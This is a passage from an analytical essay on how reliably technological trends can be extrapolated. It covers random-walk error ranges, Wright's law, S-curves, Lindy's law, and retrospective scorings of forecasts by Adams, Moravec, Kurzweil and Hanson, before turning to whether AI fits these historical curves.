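Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took a different approach. They kept a constant average growth rate and worked out how wrong its forecasts should be. Their model is a random walk with drift. They applied it to costs, but it works the same way for performance:

log y this year = log y last year + μ + a random shock

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change in the logarithm, and σ is the standard deviation of the shocks, which measures their typical size. A random walk and a fitted line give different forecasts after a surprise. Suppose chips cost 20% more this year than the trend predicted. A forecaster using a fitted line expects the price to return to the line next year, while one using a random walk expects the gap to persist. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

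The natural estimate of the drift is the average of the past yearly changes. This equals the last value minus the first, divided by the number of steps, because the intermediate values cancel. The central forecast therefore depends only on the two ends of the record, so a forecaster who starts the record in an unusually bad year gets a faster trend.

Forecasts from this model go wrong for two reasons. Future shocks accumulate, which adds σ² to the variance of the error for every year ahead, or σ²τ over τ years. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong. If it comes from m past steps, its variance is σ²/m, and since the forecaster applies the same mistake every year for τ years, it contributes σ²τ²/m. Together these give

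variance of the error = σ²(τ + τ²/m).

The second part grows faster than the first, and the two are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the historical record.

For example, suppose the natural logarithm of a technology's performance has risen by 0.35 a year, a doubling time of about two years, with σ = 0.2 and 20 past steps. Over ten years the expected rise is 3.5, so the central forecast is growth by a factor of e^3.5, or about 33. The variance is 0.04 × (10 + 100/20) = 0.6, which gives a standard deviation of 0.77. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations in each direction, from 1.98 to 5.02 on the logarithmic scale, or from about 7-fold to 150-fold growth. In terms of dates, the ends of the range correspond to running about four years behind or ahead of the central forecast.

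This calculation treats σ as known. In practice the forecaster has to estimate it from the same 20 steps, which widens the range slightly. Farmer and Lafond found good evidence that shocks carry over, so a good year tends to follow a good year. Technologies that improve faster also tend to improve more erratically. The line Farmer and Lafond fitted through their data implies a σ of about 0.29 for a drift of 0.35. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

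| Assumption | 95% range after ten years |
|---|---|
| σ = 0.2 and known, 20 past steps | 7 to 150-fold |
| σ estimated from the 20 steps | 6.5 to 170-fold |
| Half of each shock repeats in the next year | 4.6 to 240-fold |
| σ = 0.29 | 3.7 to 300-fold |
| Only 5 past steps | 3.9 to 280-fold |

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making forecasts from past dates. At each date, they estimated the drift from only the previous five yearly changes, then forecast every later year for which they had data, up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. A version of the formula that allows for carried-over shocks described the actual errors well. They could then give probabilities for particular outcomes, such as a 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Expert forecasts rarely come with a tested error rate, and for decades forecasts of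 US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three.

The test favours the method in one respect. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, petrol and crude oil. They chose which to drop using each technology's complete record, which a forecaster halfway through that record would not have had. Their error rates therefore apply to technologies that the forecaster already knows will keep improving on average.

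### What the range leaves out

The formula also assumes that the drift and σ stay the same, so its range does not allow for a structural break and can be far too narrow. In Nordhaus's data, computing per dollar rose about 9-fold between 1975 and 1985. With ten past steps and a σ of 0.2, the formula would have given a forecaster in 1985 a 95% range of roughly 1.5- to 50-fold for the next ten years. At the rate Nordhaus measured for those ten years, the actual increase was about 1,700-fold.

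Farmer and Lafond accept that trends sometimes break. Several trends in their own data broke, so the errors they measured already include the effects of breaks, and they conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Their argument is good for a typical technology over a decade or so, but much less reassuring for computing over several decades, because most of their 53 technologies are chemicals, only four are computer hardware or components, and many of the records are 15 or 20 years long.

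Singh and colleagues cite Farmer and Lafond as showing that each technology improves at a constant long-run rate, while Nagy and colleagues rejected a constant rate in all six of their series. The length of the records also explains this apparent contradiction. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century, and a gently bending curve looks straight over a short period. Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over about 50 years or less.

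A forecaster can allow for a break by giving it a probability. If the worked example includes a one-in-five chance that the drift immediately falls from 0.35 to 0.10, the bottom of the 95% range drops from 7-fold to about 1.1-fold. Choosing that probability takes judgement, because historical data can inform it but not determine it, and the choice affects the lower limit more than anything in the formula does.

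### Wright's law

All the curves so far use time as the only input, although a calendar does not improve anything. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aircraft, proposed that costs depend on experience instead. Under Wright's law, each given percentage increase in cumulative production, meaning everything made so far, brings a fixed percentage fall in cost. As a formula,

cost = a × X^(−w),

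where X is cumulative production and a and w are constants. If w is 0.32, each doubling of X cuts the cost by 20%.

Wright's law and Moore's law are equivalent when cumulative production grows exponentially. If cumulative production X grows at a rate g, so that X = X₀e^(gt), Wright's formula becomes a constant times e^(−wgt), and cost falls by a constant percentage per year, as in Moore's law. With 15% annual growth, cumulative production doubles about every five years, so a cost that falls 20% per doubling also falls 20% about every five years.

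The two laws give different forecasts when production stops accelerating. Suppose yearly output in this example stays flat from now on. Cumulative production then takes about 8 years to double and about 15 more to double again. Under Wright's law, cost falls to 64% of today's level in those 23 years, compared with about 36% if it had kept falling at the old yearly rate.

MIT News reports that Nagy, Farmer, Trancik and Quan Bui tested several such formulas on past costs and production in 62 industries. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Production had grown roughly exponentially in many of these industries, so the data could barely distinguish the two. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount. Agreement between the two laws is therefore little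 evidence that a forecast is right.

The two laws also suggest different policies, because under Wright's law a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it. But falling costs also increase sales, so a correlation between production and cost does not show which caused the other. Production during the Second World War is a better test, since governments ordered weapons to fight the war rather than because prices had fallen. Singh and colleagues cite a 2020 study of that period, which attributed about half of the fall in the cost of military products to experience and half to a trend that continued regardless of production.

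### Where an S-curve levels off

Modis disagreed with Kurzweil about when growth will level off, and in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) he tried to put a limit on how much growth remains. He first calculated how far a logistic curve departs from the matching exponential. The exponential is only 11% higher when the logistic curve has reached 10% of its ceiling, 33% higher at a quarter of the ceiling, and twice as high at half.

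Modis then estimated where the "knee" of the curve falls, Kurzweil's term for the point at which a growing quantity starts to transform society. In three examples (American oil production, transistors per chip and world population), he placed it at 7 to 13% of the ceiling. If computing was near its knee, as Kurzweil believed, it could grow at most about 14-fold, far too little for a singularity.

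This argument needs a ceiling, and Modis had no reliable way to find one. For transistors, he required the curve to level off by the late 2020s, so the data did not determine the result. For world population, the ceiling depends on where the data start. His fit to the years 1900 to 2009 levels off below 10 billion people. His fit to the years 0 to 2000 gives a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, with an error of up to 75%. (He also puts the population at 23% of that ceiling, which would make it about 26 billion.)

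His best-known miss was in 2005, when he forecast that American internet use would level off at 72%. It is now about 92%. He also expected the European Union to stay close to 67%, and the rest of the world to rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years. Fisher and Severini point out that S-curves suit a quantity with a natural maximum, such as a percentage of the population, much better than they suit the history of technology as a whole. The internet forecast should therefore have been one of the easier cases.

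Modis had allowed for a second S-curve after about a decade of slow growth. That is a reasonable description of how technologies spread, but it makes his theory hard to test, because a new S-curve can explain any growth past the old ceiling. Kurzweil's theory is hard to test too, because when a technology levels off, he can answer that its successor has not arrived yet.

Some S-curve forecasts do work. Using data up to 1988, Modis predicted that AIDS would level off at about 2.3% of all deaths in the United States, while others were forecasting a catastrophe. Deaths followed his curve until 1995, then fell as treatment improved.

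Recent statistical work helps explain the misses. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) shows that the usual fitting methods tend to put the ceiling too low, even when 30% of the curve is visible. Modis had seen much more than 30% of the American internet curve, so this bias may not account for his error, but it is a concern for anyone fitting an S-curve to a young technology.

Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, found a better method. They collected data on the growth of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and used what these had in common to forecast each one from its early data. Their central forecasts were typically within a factor of two, even decades ahead and with only 5% of the growth complete. The result applies to how widely people use a technology, not how well it performs, and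 it comes from technologies that had already completed an S-curve. For solar power, which has not completed one, they forecast 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year in 2050, with 90% probability. Wagenvoort's thesis uses much the same method but gives 13 to 470, so the width of the range depends on details of the model.

Forecasters have not settled on one curve. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies that extrapolated trends and noted that the field still has no generally accepted best method. *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (Tankwa, 2026) recommends treating S-curves as observed regularities rather than as causes or universal laws. On that view, a technology slows because customers, materials or ideas run out, not because it is on an S-curve, and a forecaster can look directly for signs of that.

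### How long an unexplained trend should last

Forecasters can know that growth must eventually stop without knowing when. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander lists forecasters who wrongly expected a trend to level off. United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to stabilise, and energy forecasters repeatedly predicted that solar installations would stop accelerating. The same mistake appears in an early-2026 paper on AI capabilities.

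Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand its causes. For someone who does not understand them, he proposes Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted already. The reasoning is that an observer has probably not arrived at a special moment, such as the last 1% of the trend's life. If a trend has lasted T years, the probability that it lasts at least another s years is

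T / (T + s).

Alexander dates the current trend in AI to 2019, so T is 7. The chance that the trend lasts at least two more years is 7/9, or 78%, which gives his 22% chance that it ends sooner. The chance that it lasts at least seven more years is one half.

This is a good reply to someone who claims that a trend is about to end just because all trends end, but it is an extremely vague forecast. The same formula gives a central 90% range of about four months to 133 years for the trend's remaining life. The result also depends on the start date chosen. Counting from 2017, another date Alexander mentions, lowers the chance of an end within two years from 22% to 18%.

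The assumption that the observer has not arrived at a special moment can also fail. People often start to debate how long a trend will last because they have seen signs of trouble, such as rising costs. The formula also counts a speed-up, as well as a slowdown, as the end of a trend. In 1944, someone applying it to computing costs, which had shown no clear trend since 1850, would have expected about 94 more years of the same, with only a 1% chance of a change within a year. In Nordhaus's data, the most likely date of the break is 1944.

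### Milestones that crowd towards the present

A forecaster needs a series before the choice of curve matters, and some series are smooth because of how someone built them. Nagy and colleagues quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". Choosing which events to include gives a forecaster the same freedom.

Early in his 2005 book, Kurzweil uses a chart of milestones in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the internet, to argue that evolution and technology have been accelerating for billions of years. Modis assembled the data from about a dozen independent timelines and a few others. He grouped 302 events into 28 clusters and treated each cluster as one milestone. Modis acknowledges that he supplied the dates for one timeline himself, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that a third was a biology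 professor's class assignment.

The measure is a bigger problem than the sources. Modis defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduced multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all 28 were equally important. It follows that

change = constant / time until the next milestone.

Nobody measured any change. The chart shows only that recent milestones are closer together, and the assumption of equal importance turns that into acceleration.

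Modis dates his milestones in years before 2000. The printing press and the Renaissance come at 539 years, the steam engine at 223, and radio and the car at 100, so each gap is a little over half of the time that remained until 2000. Across the whole list, every gap but the last covers between 35% and 75% of the remaining time. The milestones therefore converge on 2000, about when Modis compiled them. If the pattern arises only because people remember recent events in more detail, a scholar in 1500 who followed the same procedure would have found history converging on 1500. Modis raises this possibility at the end of his paper, and it is probably the strongest objection to Kurzweil's chart.

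Even someone who trusts the milestones cannot forecast much from them. Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to the same 28 milestones. The exponential put the next five in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change soon afterwards. The logistic put the next two in 2033 and 2078. Modis thought the lack of an obvious candidate by 2012 counted against the exponential. But a defender could nominate some event for each of the exponential's dates, and the definition of a milestone is not precise enough to decide whether those events qualify.

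### Eight hundred years of small arms

Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, used better data but chose their measure more freely. They compared more than 120 infantry weapons, from the longbow of 1180 to modern assault rifles. No single property improved steadily. The energy of the projectile, for example, rose and fell over the centuries. They therefore looked for a combination of properties that did follow a regular curve, and named it a "Figure of Regularity":

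score = constant × velocity^a × range^b × projectile mass^c × rate of fire^d

They chose the exponents b, c and d together with the curve over time, so that the scores would lie as close as possible to the curve. They fixed the exponent a at 2 to make the score resemble kinetic energy. The resulting smooth superexponential trend over 800 years accounted for 95.5% of the variation.

That figure is much less impressive than it would be for a measure chosen in advance. The procedure searches for a combination of properties that rises smoothly, and it was likely to find one because several of the properties improved enormously between the longbow and the assault rifle. Kott and colleagues tried five curves over time, and each explained between 94% and 96% of the variation, but with different exponents. The exponent for rate of fire ranged from 0.02 to 0.92, so firing ten times as fast multiplies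 a weapon's score by about 1.05 under one curve and by more than 8 under another. We therefore can't tell from the long trend how much soldiers gained from faster fire, or whether small arms improved exponentially or faster than exponentially.

Kott and colleagues rejected the plain exponential because it gave rate of fire almost no weight, which they considered implausible. Using outside knowledge this way is sensible, but it means they did not choose the curve from the data alone. They also fitted the formulas to weapons from before 1800 or 1900 and compared the forecasts with later weapons. The average error for their preferred curve was 11%. They probably measured this on the logarithmic scale, in which case an 11% error at the level of today's best rifles is a factor of nearly five.

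They used the trend to forecast that the logarithm of the best score would rise by 0.80 between their study and 2050, about a sixfold improvement. To check whether this was feasible, they added up the gains that current research might bring. A 10% increase in velocity would add 0.08, a 70% increase in range 0.54, and bullets 80% heavier 0.16, for a total of 0.78, almost exactly the forecast. But they considered any increase in range from 50 to 100% plausible, which would put the total anywhere from 0.65 to 0.95. The same research programmes could therefore have supported a forecast well below or well above the trend.

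## How earlier forecasts of this kind turned out

Forecasters have been extrapolating technological trends for more than a century, and many of the dates in their forecasts have passed. Comparing these forecasts with what happened tests the method without relying on any error formula, but scoring them is hard because many are vague and people remember them selectively.

### Scoring an old forecast

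Scoring a forecast fairly starts with checking the date and conditions in the original text. Von Foerster's doomsday paper named an exact day in its title but gave a margin of error of 5.5 years. In their classification of AI predictions, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) use "plan" for a prediction that a project would succeed if someone chose to carry it out. If nobody attempts the project, the prediction is still untested when its date passes.

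The scorer should also decide what counts as success before checking what happened. It is easy to tell whether a computer has beaten the world chess champion, but two honest people could disagree about whether computers had become "largely invisible" by 2019, as Kurzweil predicted.

A high score can also mean that the predictions were easy. The programmer Dan Luu, who compared the records of well-known futurists, gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, mostly because Caplan bets against other people's wild predictions. A useful score therefore compares a forecaster with a simple rule, such as "nothing much will change".

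Failed forecasts that nobody republished are the hardest to count. Suppose fifty people each choose a different year between 1980 and 2029 for an event that happens in that period. One of them will get the year exactly right, even if they chose at random, and that person's book is the one likely to be reprinted.

### Henry Adams and the end of thought

In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter dated 1904 in his autobiography, the historian Henry Adams tried to measure progress by coal. He estimated that the power people got from the world's coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Engines in 1900 got three to four times as much power from each ton as engines in 1840, so the tonnage itself must have doubled only every 14 or 15 years. As a check, he took the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer in 1905 and halved it for each earlier decade, which gave a plausible 234 horsepower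 for 1835.

Adams had no such figures for the years before 1820 or for forces other than heat, so he assumed them. He suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century, then carried the same rate back to 1400 "to save trouble". He also applied the law to the human mind. He expected every American alive in 2000 to know how to control unlimited power and to be "a sort of God compared with any former creation of nature".

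Ten more doublings would have multiplied coal power about a thousandfold by 2000. But world coal output rose less than tenfold over the century, and better engines could not have made up the difference.

Adams turned this acceleration into dates in an essay he finished in January 1909, which was published after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). He borrowed the idea of phases from physics and proposed that human thought changes abruptly from one phase to the next, as water does from ice to liquid to steam. In his scheme, a Religious Phase lasted until about 1600 and a Mechanical Phase from 1600 to 1900. He assumed that each phase lasts the square root of the number of years in the one before. The Electric Phase would therefore last about 17.5 years, until 1917, and an Ethereal Phase of about four years would then bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities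 in the year 1921".

He made one rough check of this rule by applying it backwards in time. It gives a Religious Phase of 90,000 years (300²), and he noted that few anthropologists would date the beginning of human thought to less than 100,000 years ago.

Adams's rule has a basic mathematical flaw, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. The table shows the results of applying the rule to the same 300 years in different units.

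| Unit | Electric Phase ends | Ethereal Phase ends |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 1905 | 1905 |
| Years | 1917 | 1921 |
| Decades | 1955 | 1978 |
| Centuries | 2073 | 2205 |

If one keeps applying the rule, the phases never end. Further phases would last about two years, then 1.4, then 1.2, approaching one year each. Adams placed the limit of thought in 1921 only because he stopped after two more phases.

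As an alternative, Adams considered in the essay that the Mechanical Phase might last another hundred years, until 2000. The next two phases would then last 20 and about 4.5 years, so the last would end around 2025. He called the difference negligible because the last phase would be hardly any longer, but the end date moved by more than a century.

Fisher and Severini write that Adams expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by or before 2025. Adams used that phrase for the whole twentieth century, and the first date he calculated was 1921. Readers who remember only 2025 will think he came close to predicting when AI would grow as it is growing now.

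Adams was also unclear about what would happen after the last phase. He thought progress might stop indefinitely, or people might gain control of cosmic forces. He added that physicists should try other values if his did not fit the facts. Science plainly did not reach its limit in 1921, but hardly any later history could have contradicted a forecast that allowed for such different outcomes.

### Moravec's moving dates

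Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used a better-defined quantity, operations per second. He estimated how many a computer would need to match the brain, then extended the trend in the cost of computing to find when such a machine would be affordable. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how his dates had changed over thirty years. The table combines this account with two of his articles from the 1990s.

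| Forecast made | Operations per second | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories made | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | 2020s |
| 1999 | 10^14 | A robot with human intellectual abilities | 2040 |

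The early dates were plans in Armstrong and Sotala's sense. Moravec's 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* argued that engineers could close a millionfold gap between computers and brains in ten years with a project on the scale of the Apollo moon landings, but nobody started such a project.

His forecast dates moved later mostly because he assumed a cheaper machine. Cutting the machine's price from about $3 billion to $1,000 takes about 21 doublings of computing per dollar, and raising his brain estimate a hundredfold adds nearly seven more. At one doubling every 18 months, these 28 doublings take 42 years, roughly the gap between his first date and the 2020s. So the cost trend he extended was not the main reason his dates moved.

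Hans Moravec based his later estimates of the brain's computing power on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he calculated that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points ten times a second. A robot's vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching it would take 10^14 instructions per second. He had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10^13.

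Moravec's hardware forecasts did well. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010. By 2004 Virginia Tech had passed that speed with 1,100 Macintosh computers costing about $6 million. Graphics cards sold for around $1,000 in the mid-2020s come close to his 1998 forecast. They perform tens of trillions of calculations per second, and more than 10^14 in the shorter number formats that AI programs use.

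Moravec's forecasts of what the machines would do were less accurate. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he predicted that by 2010 robots as big as people, with minds like a lizard's, would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Robots with minds like those of mice, monkeys and finally people would follow as computers became faster. Small robot vacuum cleaners were common by 2010, but general-purpose household robots were not.

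AI systems also gained abilities in a different order from the one Moravec forecast. By late 2026 they could often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and they had proved theorems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, but no robot on sale could do ordinary housework as reliably as a person. Moravec had explained that calculation is easy for computers and perception is hard, but he based his timetable on the size of animal brains, so it put abstract reasoning last.

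He also stated in advance what would count against his view. If computing power was not enough, he wrote, robots would still lack some animal or human skill even after their computing power matched that of the whole brain. Housework may be such a skill, or robots may only be taking longer to master it.

In his 1998 paper, Moravec expected large computers to learn from big sets of training data under human supervision, and manufacturers then to copy the results into many cheaper machines. AI companies now work in much this way, so this forecast has held up better than the paper's dates. Moravec based those dates on when a $1,000 machine would be powerful enough, because he thought nobody would use a supercomputer costing tens of millions of dollars to do what a person can do. Copying removes that objection, because it spreads the cost of one expensive training run over every copy.

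In an exchange published as Hanson and Moravec (1998), Hanson questioned Moravec's central claim that AI improves as fast as researchers' computers do. He asked whose computer mattered, and pointed out that if it was the typical researcher's, one could speed up progress by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. He meant this as a challenge to Moravec's claim, but AI companies have since concentrated enormous amounts of computing on a few projects.

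### Scorings of Kurzweil

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made detailed predictions for 2009 and 2019, and several people have scored them.

| Scorer | What they scored | Share judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | The same 172 statements | 30% |
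| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 statements for 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | A Wikipedia list of his predictions | 7% |

The first score comes from IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, which calls scoring Kurzweil "a difficult and contentious exercise". Kurzweil gave himself the second in his 2010 report, *How My Predictions Are Faring*. Both scores include predictions he considered "essentially correct".

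Stuart Armstrong organised the main independent test of Kurzweil's predictions, described in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). Volunteers rated each statement on a five-point scale from true to false. According to the methods post, each volunteer worked through the statements in a different random order, so those who stopped early still covered a mixture of subjects. A group of nine volunteers judged 46% of the statements false or weakly false. The figure for a second group was 57%.

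Slashdot reported that volunteers judged 12% of the predictions for 2019 true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and could not decide about the rest. The fall from 42% to 24% in the share judged true or weakly true fits the idea that forecasts become less accurate further into the future, but the two sets of predictions also differed in content.

Luu's 7% is for the list that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis cited to support the 86% claim. Such a large gap must come partly from different standards. Kurzweil often counted a technology as common if people could buy it, while others expected to see it in everyday use. The scores also depend on how the scorer divides the text. Armstrong counted the prediction that intelligent roads would carry long-distance traffic and the remark that local roads would remain conventional as two separate statements, so Kurzweil could be wrong about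 the new technology and still get half the credit. The independent scores are more believable than Kurzweil's own, but none of them measures forecasting skill, because nobody asked other people to make predictions on the same subjects in 1999.

### Hardware, software and use

Kurzweil's method should work best for hardware, where he had data. He predicted that an ordinary computer in 2019 would perform 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compared this with an Apple desktop computer that cost over $10,000 and performed 1.1 × 10^13, about 1,800 times fewer. Closing that gap would take nearly 11 doublings, which is about 11 years at the yearly doubling Kurzweil expected, or 40 years at the 3.7-year doubling time that Coyle and Hampton found for graphics processors after 2015.

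The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the blog used a single expensive desktop computer rather than the cheapest source of computing, and Kurzweil's projections relied on the simpler, less demanding calculations that neural networks use. But the shortfall is too large for these differences to explain fully. Muehlhauser and Rieber quote Kurzweil's 2005 claim that every aspect of information technology was growing exponentially, which he made just after clock speeds had stopped rising. Luu points out that engineers already expected this and that universities taught it to undergraduates. Anyone who had asked engineers, rather than looking only at the curve, would have known that making computing faster was about to get harder.

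Kurzweil was also wrong about how engineers would build computers. He expected lattices of carbon nanotubes to be common by 2019, but chip makers still used silicon. His software predictions were more accurate. He foresaw speech recognition, automatic translation of conversations, and wide use of neural networks, several of which became practical only a few years before 2019. In 1999, a forecaster who extrapolated from the performance of existing translation programs would probably not have predicted them.

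His predictions about how people would live were the least accurate. Five of his 2019 predictions were rated false by every one of Armstrong's volunteers who assessed them, and all five concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and artificial environments that people could touch. The prediction the volunteers judged most accurate was that there would still be a human underclass.

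Two of his predictions show why it is so hard to forecast how much people will use a technology from what it can do. He expected most teaching and most meetings to take place remotely by 2019. People had been able to teach and meet remotely for years but mostly chose not to. Both predictions then came true in 2020 because of the pandemic.

Some of Kurzweil's defenders say he is right about what will happen but about ten years early. Others suggest that everything takes twice as long as he expects. Both ideas can be tested, since his predictions for 2019 should look mostly right in 2029 if the first is correct and in 2039 if the second is.

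### Hanson's centuries

Forecasters have also erred by expecting too little. Modis, for example, predicted that American internet use would level off at 72%. Hanson made a much broader forecast of this kind about AI. From 2012 he asked AI researchers he knew how far their subfield had come towards human-level performance in the previous 20 years. They typically answered 5 to 10%, and most did not report acceleration. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

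The answer depends heavily on who is asked. AI Impacts calculated 372 years from Hanson's respondents but 36 years from a larger 2016 survey, in which 67% of respondents said progress was accelerating. The figure was 142 years for those with at least 20 years in their subfield.

The main objection is that the researchers made their 5 to 10% of progress while the computing available to them grew about a thousandfold, so extending their rate of progress for centuries means extending that growth too. If the price of a calculation keeps falling tenfold every 7.7 years and spending rises with the world economy at 3.5% a year, after 372 years the largest AI project would use about 10^53 times as much computing. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train, so the forecast implies a project of 10^76 operations. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025)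 puts an upper limit of 10^45 on all the useful computation in the evolution of life. Hanson's method therefore implies that human-level AI requires at least 10^31 times as much computation as human evolution did.

Hanson's mistake is to measure progress on a linear scale when its causes grow exponentially. Suppose someone invests $1,000 at 10% a year and wants $1 million. The account reaches $100,000, a tenth of the goal, after 48 years. The other nine-tenths take only 24 more years, whereas Hanson's reasoning would predict another 435.

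Hanson thinks exponential growth in hardware produces roughly linear effects on society. This is a possible defence, because each further 5% would then need another thousandfold increase. The objection is also weaker if AI research is limited by ideas rather than computing power. But a defender then has to explain why there is no easier route, given that evolution produced one.

We can't yet test a forecast for two centuries from now, but we can check the rate of progress it implies. Hanson's method predicts another 3.5 to 7% of progress towards human level between 2012 and late 2026. Actual progress appears to have been greater. In 2012 no program could hold a sensible conversation on an arbitrary subject or write a useful program from a description. By late 2026 AI systems did both routinely, and they tied with professional forecasters on the Metaculus questions.

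Erdil thinks such failures show that extending a trend works for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but fails for tasks it cannot do at all. He cites a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could do, which included none of the abilities that stood out by 2025, such as programming, mathematics and image generation. For new abilities, he recommends starting from the brain's computing power and the available training data. But Moravec used the same method, and it gave him dates as far apart as the mid-1980s and the 2020s. Erdil's examples show that extrapolating current abilities was too cautious after 2012, but they don't show that his alternative gives reliable dates.

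### What experts expected

In a review for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traced famous AI predictions to their original sources. He found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterward spoke of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

Some early forecasts were as wrong as their reputation suggests. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be designing better machines by 1978, and in 1970 moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. But people often exaggerate other forecasts. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in jobs that required handling rough surroundings flexibly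 or dealing with customers face to face. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky denied having told *Life* magazine in 1970 that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years, and the reporter had made other obvious errors, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

A survey is better evidence than famous quotations because it also includes people whose opinions were not striking enough to be quoted. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists said when they expected machines with adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The first group was clearly wrong, and by most definitions the second was too, since its period ended in 2022. The most cautious group did best, so the field was not as uniformly overconfident as the famous quotations suggest.

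Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of the forecasts in one widely used collection came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Members of such groups influence one another, so a hundred forecasts may contain only a few independent opinions.

### Trends against judgement

In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In the 1980s Kurzweil extrapolated the steady rise in chess programs' ratings and predicted that a computer would beat the champion by 1998. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline and one year before Kurzweil's. The comparison favours trend extrapolation, but Kurzweil was also forecasting over a much shorter period, and programs could already play chess well.

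*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) compared old forecasts about many technologies with what happened and tested nine possible influences on accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. Experts, however, made the largest share of forecasts that eventually came true, so they seemed better at predicting whether something would happen than when. Forecast dates were about as likely to be too late as too early. A related 2012 study by Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, also found higher success rates for quantitative trend analysis.

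These results do not prove that an expert would do better by switching to a trend line. Forecasters can extend a trend only if somebody has measured the quantity for years, so they rely on experts for questions without such data. Quantities with long records may be easier to predict by any method.

Luu, by contrast, compared individual forecasters and found that those who applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to every subject did badly, while the more accurate ones knew their subject in detail and learned from their mistakes. He picked the accurate forecasters from memory, so his sample exaggerates the difference between the two groups. His result is still compatible with the larger studies, because an engineer who knows why a trend exists can use it and notice when its causes are weakening.

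Too few long-range forecasts can be checked to show how reliable they are. By late 2026, only those made before 1987 could have been tested over 40 years, and few of these state a clear event and date. If ten independent forecasts of this length came due and five were right, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 19% to 81%. Real forecasts are also not independent, because one development can affect many of them at once. A slowdown in chip speeds made dozens of Kurzweil's predictions late, and rapid progress in neural networks made many cautious forecasts wrong.

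## Applying the trend to AI

A forecaster who extends one of these historical curves to AI assumes that AI belongs to the same reference class as the technologies the curve describes. Historians, economists and computer scientists disagree about whether it does. AI also has a short record of its own, and on most measures it has improved much faster than the long-run trends.

### Is AI part of the same revolution?

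The historian Ada Palmer counts AI as a stage in the history of the computer. In *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026), she describes people in Silicon Valley asking whether there have been six revolutions like Gutenberg's, ten years apart. She answers that there has been one, the computer, and that the personal computer, the internet, the mobile phone, social media and generative AI are iterations of it. She compares them to pamphlets, news networks and newspapers, through which the printing press kept having new effects for decades.

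In an earlier essay, Palmer (2023) defined the information revolution much more broadly, as one that has lasted twenty generations. The definition affects a forecast because computing has improved quickly in every decade since the 1940s, while a series that starts in 1450 has no stable growth rate to extend.

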